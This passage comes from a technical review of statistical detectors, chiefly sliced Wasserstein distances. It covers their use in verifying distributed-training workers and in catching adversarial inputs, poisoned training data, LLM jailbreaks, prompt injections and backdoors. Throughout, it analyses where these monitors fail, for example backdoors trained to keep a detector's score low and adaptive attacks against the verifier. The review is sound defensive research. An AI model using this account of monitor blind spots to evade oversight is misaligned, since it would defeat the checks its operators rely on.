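Adding more measures of this kind would still leave some changes undetected, because each one reduces 12.6 million numbers to a single distance from the reference, and many different tables have the same distance. A repaired theorem could therefore cover only specified kinds of attack, such as replacing the output with a constant.

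This limit matters most when attackers know how the verifier works. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) showed that attacks designed against statistical detectors of hidden-layer shifts can succeed. SENTINEL caught the one adaptive attack that its developers tried, but without a converse, that result is little evidence that it would catch others. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that their method "may not generalize to all possible adversarial strategies". Recomputing a worker's output on trusted hardware avoids this limit because it provides the correct table to compare with.

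### Would the full Wasserstein distance be enough?

One might hope to repair the theorem by showing that a small sliced distance implies a small full Wasserstein distance. The earlier bound for *p* = 1 had the exponent 1/(*d* + 1). Noroozi cites a stronger result that Carlier, Figalli, Mérigot and Wang proved in 2025. For distributions inside a ball of radius *r*,

*W*₁ ≤ *c* *r*^((*d*−1)/*d*) *SW*₁^(1/*d*)

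where *c* depends only on the dimension. Niles-Weed and Shkrob (2026), in *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances*, note that the exponent 1/*d* is the best possible in three or more dimensions.

In 1,024 dimensions, this bound rules out almost nothing. Noroozi's calculation for shifts, applied to a shift from one side of the ball to the other, gives a minimum of about 2.006 for *c*. For a ball of radius 32 and a sliced distance of 0.016, the chance value for two clean tables, the bound then allows full distances up to at least 63.7, and no two points in the ball are more than 64 apart.

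The max-sliced distance, which uses the direction along which the two distributions differ most, has a similar problem. Niles-Weed and Shkrob prove that the best possible exponent in its bound on the full Wasserstein distance is 2/(*d* + 2). At a width of *d* = 1,024, making the max-sliced distance a million times smaller lowers the bound by only 2.7%.

Even the best one-dimensional projection can reveal only a small part of the difference between two distributions. One proof constructs the distributions from many thin discs that face different ways, so that they differ only across the thickness of each disc. A projection shows this difference clearly only if its line is nearly perpendicular to the disc. From other angles, the disc's width blurs the difference. Any one line is nearly perpendicular to very few of the discs, so it misses most of the total difference.

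The two distances are much closer if the changes are small compared with the spacing between rows. Suppose each corrupted row is still nearer to its own original than to any other original row. The full Wasserstein distance between the two tables is then simply the average error per row, which also rules out the reordering problem. Niles-Weed and Shkrob prove that in this case

*W*₁ ≤ *C*√*d* *K* *SW*₁

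where *C* is a fixed constant. *K* is at most the number of rows and is smaller when the errors are small relative to the distances between rows.

In the idealized table, the closest two rows are about 40 apart, so errors shorter than about 20 meet the condition. For a shift of length 10, *K* is about 2,650 and √*d* is 32, so the bound allows the full distance to be up to about 85,000*C* times the sliced distance, although the true ratio is 40. Niles-Weed and Shkrob show that some tables come close to needing a factor proportional to *K*, so a better proof couldn't remove that factor in general. An earlier result by Park and Slepčev limits the ratio to between 32 and 45 for *p* = 2, but only if no row moves by more than about 0.0008.

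These results compare the corrupted table with the correct one, which the verifier doesn't have. The verifier has only the corrupted table's distance from the reference, and two tables can be equally far from the reference but far from each other. Tanguy and colleagues' result that enough random directions determine a set of points doesn't solve this, because it identifies the rows but not which token each row belongs to.

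### How likely is an honest majority?

The theorem also needs an honest majority at every stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues' lemma about random assignment, introduced earlier, guarantees nothing for SENTINEL's main setup, and its proof shows why. The proof assumes that each of the *w* workers at a stage is malicious with the same probability *q*. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely a sum of random values is to stray far from its mean, shows that the chance of a given stage lacking an honest majority is at most exp(−2*w*(½ − *q*)²). Multiplying this by the number of stages bounds the chance that any stage lacks one.

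If there are no malicious workers, the true chance of a malicious majority is zero, but for 16 stages of eight workers the bound is 16 × *e*⁻⁴, or 29%, which exceeds a permitted failure probability of 5%.

At that failure probability, each stage needs at least 12 workers before the lemma allows any malicious ones. With 16 per stage, it allows 19 malicious workers out of 256, or about 7%.

This inequality is too loose to guarantee honest majorities, but they may still be likely. If an organizer assigns a fixed number of malicious workers to stages at random, their probability can be calculated directly. The failure probability stays below 5% with up to 12 malicious workers among 128, and with up to 47 among 256.

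| Workers per stage | Total workers | Malicious workers the lemma allows | Malicious workers a direct calculation allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | No guarantee | 12 (9%) |
| 16 | 256 | 19 (7%) | 47 (18%) |

Both direct limits are still below the share of malicious workers in most of the experiments, which was 25% or more at each attacked stage. An organizer who expects that many malicious workers would need larger stages or some control over who joins each one.

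## Detecting manipulated inputs and backdoors from activations

Even if every worker is honest, activations can be abnormal because someone has manipulated the input or the training data. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes the network give a wrong answer. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training, often by altering some of the training data, and later activates with a trigger such as a pattern of pixels. The defender usually wants to know whether a particular input is suspicious. The sliced distance is poorly suited to this because it compares samples, and one input may give only one row.

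### Why one input is too little

The last hidden layer of an image classifier typically outputs one vector *x* per image. If a detector compares *x* with *N* reference rows *y*ⱼ, there is nothing to match or sort, because every reference row has to pair with the same point. The Wasserstein distance is then simply the average distance from *x* to the reference rows. Averaging over all directions multiplies each of these distances by the constant *M* from the previous section, which is 0.0249 in 1,024 dimensions:

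*SW*₁(*x*, *R*) = *M* × (1/*N*) Σⱼ ‖*x* − *y*ⱼ‖

For a single row, the sliced distance therefore ranks inputs exactly as the average Euclidean distance does. Using a finite number of random directions only adds noise.

In the idealized table of independent normal entries, an ordinary row has a sliced distance of about 1.13 from the reference, with a standard deviation of 0.012. Shifting the row by 10 units adds 0.027, or about two standard deviations. When a whole table of 12,288 rows shifts by the same amount, the distance measured along 50 directions rises by almost 300 standard deviations. The single-row distance also depends almost entirely on the row's norm, so a vector with a normal norm that points in a completely wrong direction gets an ordinary distance.

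A language model gives one row of activations per token, so a prompt is a small sample. If *n* independent rows come from the same distribution as a very large reference, their expected distance from it is about 1.28/√*n*, or 0.29 for 20 tokens and 0.04 for 1,000. But an unusual subject or style can shift the activations of all the tokens in a prompt together, much as an attack would.

Some detectors create a sample from one input in other ways. *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors* (2021) treats the 40,960 values in one layer as a sample of single numbers, ignoring which neuron produced each one, and compares their distribution with that of normal images using Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests and one-dimensional Wasserstein distances. *Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network* (2021) uses a network with random weights, so the same image gives a distribution of hidden outputs. The detector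 measures the 1-Wasserstein distance between that distribution and the one for training images of the predicted class.

### Pooling many inputs

The most direct solution is to collect inputs until there are enough for a two-sample test. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) does this with MMD and a Gaussian kernel. For most datasets and models, the test distinguished 50 adversarial examples from normal inputs in all 200 repetitions. Detecting an attack on support vector machines took only 10 examples, while detecting one of the attacks on neural networks took at least 100.

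These samples contained only adversarial examples. An attacker who sends one adversarial image among many normal ones is much harder to detect. Suppose that one image in 100 is adversarial and its activation vector has shifted by 10 units. In the idealized table, this adds at most 0.0025 to the sliced distance, while sampling error alone gives about 0.13. Even a successful test would show only that the batch was unusual, without identifying the adversarial image.

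Pooling suits poisoned training data better, because attackers usually alter many examples in a similar way and the defender has the whole dataset. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) collects the last hidden layer's activations for all training images with the same label, reduces their dimension, and splits them into two clusters. In a poisoned class, the altered images tend to form their own cluster.

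Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, use a Wasserstein distance to find the poisoned class. Instead of activations, they use input gradients, which show how the loss would change if each pixel changed. A backdoored network relies heavily on the trigger, so they expect the gradients of poisoned images to be large where the trigger is. For each class, the method has four steps:

1. Compute the input gradient for every training image with that label and scale it to length 1.
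2. Find the direction in which these gradients have the largest average squared projection, and project them onto it. This gives one number per image.
3. Split the numbers into two clusters.
4. Compute the Wasserstein distance between the clusters, with *p* = 2.

In a clean class, the clustering cuts a single group roughly in half, so the two parts are close together. In a poisoned class, it tends to separate clean images from altered ones. The method flags the class with the largest distance if that distance divided by the average for the other classes exceeds a threshold.

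This method uses a single direction chosen from the data, whereas the sliced Wasserstein distance averages over many directions. It also differs from the max-sliced distance because its direction maximizes the size of the projected gradients, not the distance between the clusters, which exist only after the projection.

Chan and Ong tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added either a faint second image or a single coloured pixel to 10% of the images in one class, then relabelled those images as another class. The poisoned class had the largest distance in all 18 runs, which covered nine pairs of classes with both kinds of trigger. In 15 runs, its distance was at least four times the next largest.

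In the hardest case, a faint image was added to pictures of cars, which were then labelled as dogs. The distance was 0.00365 for the dog class and 0.00360 for the next-highest class. The dog class's distance was only 1.42 times the average of the other classes. In another run, the largest distance among the nine clean classes was 1.60 times the average of the remaining eight. A threshold low enough to catch the hardest case would therefore probably flag some clean datasets. The 18 runs don't measure how often that would happen, because each contains a poisoned class.

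After finding the class, Chan and Ong clustered its images again, using gradients computed for the class from which the altered images came. This identified 84% to 100% of the poisoned images, while activation clustering identified 6% to 97%. They then relabelled the images they had found, added the recovered trigger to images of other classes, and retrained the network for one epoch. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from at most 17% to at least 81%, and accuracy on clean images fell by no more than about one percentage point.

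*Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2022) also searches for clusters, but it compares maps of how much each part of an image contributed to the network's decision. It uses an unsliced variant of the Wasserstein distance too, Gromov-Wasserstein, which compares the distances within one set of points with those within another.

### Comparing one image neuron by neuron

If a detector has only one image to check, it can compare each neuron's value with the values for earlier images. Nwaigwe, Carboni and colleagues (2023) build a Wasserstein ratio this way in *Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection*, using each neuron's degree instead of using its activation directly. To compute the degrees, they estimate how much each connection between neurons contributed to the output and keep the strongest 1%. A neuron's degree is the number of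 remaining connections going out of it minus the number coming in.

The detector stores the degrees of every neuron for two groups of images that the network assigns to the same class: clean images that belong there, and adversarial images that don't. For a new image, it computes

ratio = Σⱼ *W*₁(*z*ⱼ, clean degrees of neuron *j*) / Σⱼ *W*₁(*z*ⱼ, adversarial degrees of neuron *j*)

where *z*ⱼ is the degree of neuron *j* for the new image. A low ratio means that the image resembles the clean group. Since *z*ⱼ is one number, each Wasserstein distance is just an average absolute difference.

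For example, suppose a neuron has degree 5 for the new image, degrees 4, 5 and 6 for three clean images, and degrees 1, 2 and 3 for three adversarial ones. The new image's degree differs by an average of 2/3 from the clean images and 3 from the adversarial ones, so the ratio is 0.22 and the image looks clean. The full detector adds up the distances over many neurons before dividing. It uses only neurons whose average degree is higher for clean images than for adversarial ones, either across all classes or within the predicted class.

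Nwaigwe and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. On three large networks and two colour image datasets, the version that chooses neurons for each class had an AUC between 88.5% and 100%. The AUC of the version that uses the same neurons for all classes was as low as 64.2%.

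Both versions did worse than guessing on a small digit classifier under the Carlini-Wagner attack, with AUCs of 39.7% and 41.3%. This attack searches for a very small change that still makes the network misclassify the input. The version with shared neurons used only seven neurons. The theoretical argument for the ratio assumes many independent neurons, so poor results with so few aren't surprising.

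The detector also needs adversarial examples for its second group, and the chosen neurons depend on the attack, so these scores measure how well it recognizes kinds of attack it has already seen. Like KS tests on single columns, it can miss changes in how the neurons' values occur together.

Nwaigwe and colleagues compared their ratio with Random Subspace Analysis, a 2022 method by Drenkow and colleagues that is closer to slicing. It applies several random projections to each layer's activations. In each projected space, it finds the class whose average activations are nearest to the image's, and it checks how well the results agree. It projects onto spaces of several dimensions instead of lines, and it doesn't compute a Wasserstein distance.

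The ratio did better in most tests. One exception was on CIFAR-10 images in the InceptionResNetV2 network, where the random projections detected DeepFool, another attack that looks for small changes, with an AUC of 98.6%, compared with 88.5% for the better ratio. Random projections can therefore carry useful information about a single image, though their results varied greatly between networks.

### Following one input through the layers

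Another approach checks whether an input's activations are consistent across layers. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) assume that an adversarial change grows sharply at a few layers and stays fairly steady elsewhere. An altered picture of a cat might produce activations typical of a cat in the early layers, then suddenly produce activations typical of a dog in a later one.

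To find such a mismatch, they train small networks to reconstruct the activations of each earlier layer from those of the last hidden layer, using only clean images. For a new image, the detector records the squared reconstruction error *e*ₖ at each layer *k*. It converts these errors into shares that add up to 1 with the softmax function, which gives most of the weight to the largest error. The score is

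(log *K* − entropy of the shares) × log(average error)

where *K* is the number of layers compared. Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread, and the first factor is zero when they are all equal.

Suppose four layers have errors of 1, 1, 5 and 1. The third layer gets almost 95% of the weight, and the score is 0.78. If all four errors are 2, the average is the same but the score is zero. So the detector responds to a concentrated error and can miss one that affects every layer equally.

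The anomaly appears to be in the layer with the largest share. This is the layer whose activations fit those of the last hidden layer least well, but the change may have started to grow in a different layer. For example, if an image looks like a cat up to layer 5 and like a dog afterwards, several layers before the switch may be hard to reconstruct.

Some attacks leave no clear peak because they mainly affect the final class scores, or logits. Yun and colleagues therefore add a second test, which applies a few learned transformations that change the hidden activations of clean images but hardly affect their predicted class. An image is suspicious if its prediction changes a lot relative to the change in its hidden activations. The table shows the AUC of each test and of the two combined, for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10.

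| Attack | Reconstruction | Logits | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step along the gradient) | 99.93% | 97.50% | 99.85% |
| PGD (many small steps) | 96.89% | 98.61% | 99.37% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.99% | 97.08% | 99.91% |
| AutoAttack (several attacks together) | 99.99% | 99.60% | 99.99% |
| Square (random search without gradients) | 85.38% | 97.47% | 95.95% |

PGD and Square, the two attacks on which the logit test did better, produced smooth error curves without a sharp peak, which fits the proposed explanation. Under Square, the reconstruction test was so weak that combining it with the logit test did worse than using the logit test alone.

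The method needs no adversarial examples for training, but the added networks are about 1.5 times as large as the small classifier they protect. Yun and colleagues tested it only on convolutional image networks, so its performance on Transformers is unknown. Attackers did much better when they targeted both the detector and the classifier. At a 5% false alarm rate and the larger of two perturbation sizes, the defence held for only 33.7% of images.

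Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, apply a related idea to language models. Their detector checks a prompt before the model generates its first token. It uses only the vector at the prompt's last token, so it has one row per layer, and measures how that vector changes from each layer to the next:

**δ**ₗ = **h**ₗ₊₁ − **h**ₗ

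The detector estimates the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate of this jump from 200 clean prompts. For a new prompt, it subtracts the means, divides by the standard deviations and uses the length of the result as the layer's score. This heavily weights coordinates that normally vary little. For example, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 that moves by 0.1 contributes 10 standard deviations. In the sliced distance, the same change is a shift of length 0.1, which is far too small to detect.

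The detector next standardizes each layer's score and combines the layers with a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the scores usually vary together. Suppose two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.9. If both scores are two standard deviations above average, the combined distance is only 2.1. If one is two above and the other two below, the distance is 8.9, because scores that usually rise and fall together have moved in opposite directions. The distance is therefore sensitive mainly to anomalies that break the usual correlation, although Min and colleagues describe it more generally as capturing anomalies spread over correlated layers.

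The combined distance determines whether the prompt is blocked, but the individual layer scores show where the anomaly is. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the clearest differences were in layers 0 to 5. For prompt injections, which hide instructions in material such as an email, they were in layers 9 to 25. Backdoors usually showed up in later layers, but the best layer for detecting them varied. It was in the last third of Gemma-2 for 11 of 14 backdoors, and in the middle third of Llama-3 for 7 of 14.

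Min and colleagues found these locations by comparing many known attacks with clean prompts. The comparison shows which layers are informative on average, but not how reliably the scores would locate the anomaly in a single unknown prompt.

The experiments covered 56 combinations of model, backdoor and harmful behaviour. The table shows the average share of triggered prompts that the detector missed. The main results exclude two combinations in which the backdoored model also misbehaved on clean prompts, which made its clean and triggered activations nearly overlap.

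| Model | Triggered prompts that passed | With all combinations | Clean prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

The detector let few triggered prompts through, but it blocked about one clean prompt in seven, more than the target of one in ten. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to random variation in a calibration set of only 200 prompts. But random variation should sometimes push the false alarm rate below the target, and the reported ranges are above 10% for jailbreaks and prompt injections too.

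The calibration method probably contributes. It leaves out one prompt at a time when estimating how the layers vary together, but it still includes that prompt in the means and standard deviations. This makes the calibration prompts look slightly more normal than new ones, which sets the threshold too low.

The detector also flagged between 92% and 100% of jailbreaks that use a well-known role-play template, and between 62% and 100% of other jailbreaks. But it also flagged 27% of plainly worded harmful requests without a jailbreak on Llama-3, and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. Min and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the larger model recognizes harmful content, but the requests may just differ from the calibration prompts. A generic calibration set also failed to transfer to emails and questions about code, so the detector responds to unfamiliar material as well as to manipulation.

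The detector caught every prompt injection in which the hidden instructions were ordinary text. When the injection was code inside a question about code, the detector caught 43% on Llama-3 and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. Attackers who trained a backdoor to keep the detector's score low got up to 76.5% of triggered prompts past it.

Comparing layers could also help detect reordered rows, which the sliced distance misses. A Transformer layer adds its output to each token's incoming vector, so swapping rows would make many tokens' vectors appear to change by an unusually large amount. A verifier with the tables from before and after the layer, as in SENTINEL, could check for this without rerunning the layer. However, Min and colleagues tested only manipulated prompts and backdoored models.

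### Detectors that use the sliced distance

A search for sliced Wasserstein detectors of manipulated inputs or training data found one related method, which detects images from unknown classes and doesn't use hidden activations. *A sliced-Wasserstein distance-based approach for out-of-class-distribution detection* (Shifat-E-Rabbi, Rubaiyat and colleagues, 2023) treats each image as a distribution of brightness over a plane. One image then provides many weighted points instead of a single row, and slicing works well because the points are in two dimensions.

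One method projects an image onto lines at different angles and transforms each projection so that Euclidean distances between transformed images correspond to sliced Wasserstein distances. For each known class, it finds the subspace spanned by the transformed training images. The distance from a new image to the nearest subspace shows how well the image fits any known class.

To set a threshold, Shifat-E-Rabbi and colleagues estimate the distribution of these distances for validation images of each class. They reject a new image if the probability that a member of the class would be that far away is below α. The next table compares their method's accuracy with that of the best method that can't reject images.

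| Images | Best without rejection | α = 1% | α = 5% | α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 74.80% | 86.74% | 95.44% | 92.69% |
| Cells under a microscope | 63.05% | 71.41% | 76.48% | 79.45% |
| Brain scans | 18.71% | 54.49% | 62.77% | 66.77% |

A classifier that has to choose a known class gets every image from an unknown class wrong, so the comparison shows the value of being able to reject an image. It doesn't test whether the sliced distance is better than other ways of rejecting images.

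On the digit images, the other classifiers all scored about 75%, which suggests that about a quarter of the test images came from the unknown class. If so, the method caught only about half of these at α = 1%, but nearly all at α = 5%. Shifat-E-Rabbi and colleagues didn't test adversarial examples, so there is little evidence here on whether the method would catch images that someone has altered to look normal to the detector.

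A non-exhaustive search found no sliced Wasserstein detector for backdoors, adversarial batches, or dishonest participants in federated or split learning. Several methods in these areas use the ordinary Wasserstein distance. *WOOD* (2021) measures how far a single test image is from the distribution of normal images.

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the results to a server. *MARS* (2025), by Wan et al., gives every neuron in each participant's model a score for how strongly it may be involved in a backdoor. It keeps each model's highest scores and groups the models by the Wasserstein distance between these sets of scores. Slicing is unnecessary here because each neuron's score is a single number.

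*Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers* (2023) compares the logits from different devices. In one example, the 1-Wasserstein distance consistently placed the two dishonest devices closer to each other than to the honest ones, while two entry-by-entry distances did not.

Split learning is closer to pipeline training, because a client computes the first layers and a server computes the rest. In *SplitGuard* (2021), the client sometimes sends random labels to test whether the server is training the intended model. An honest server should return noticeably different gradients for real and random labels. If the server is training for another objective that ignores the labels, the two sets of gradients look alike. The sliced distance would be a natural way to compare these two samples of vectors, but SplitGuard uses a different score.

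The sliced distance is more established in training than in detection. *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory* (2023) uses it to make a network more robust by bringing the distributions for adversarial and normal images closer. Nguyen describes a 2021 backdoor attack that uses a variant of the sliced distance as a penalty on hidden activations while learning the trigger.
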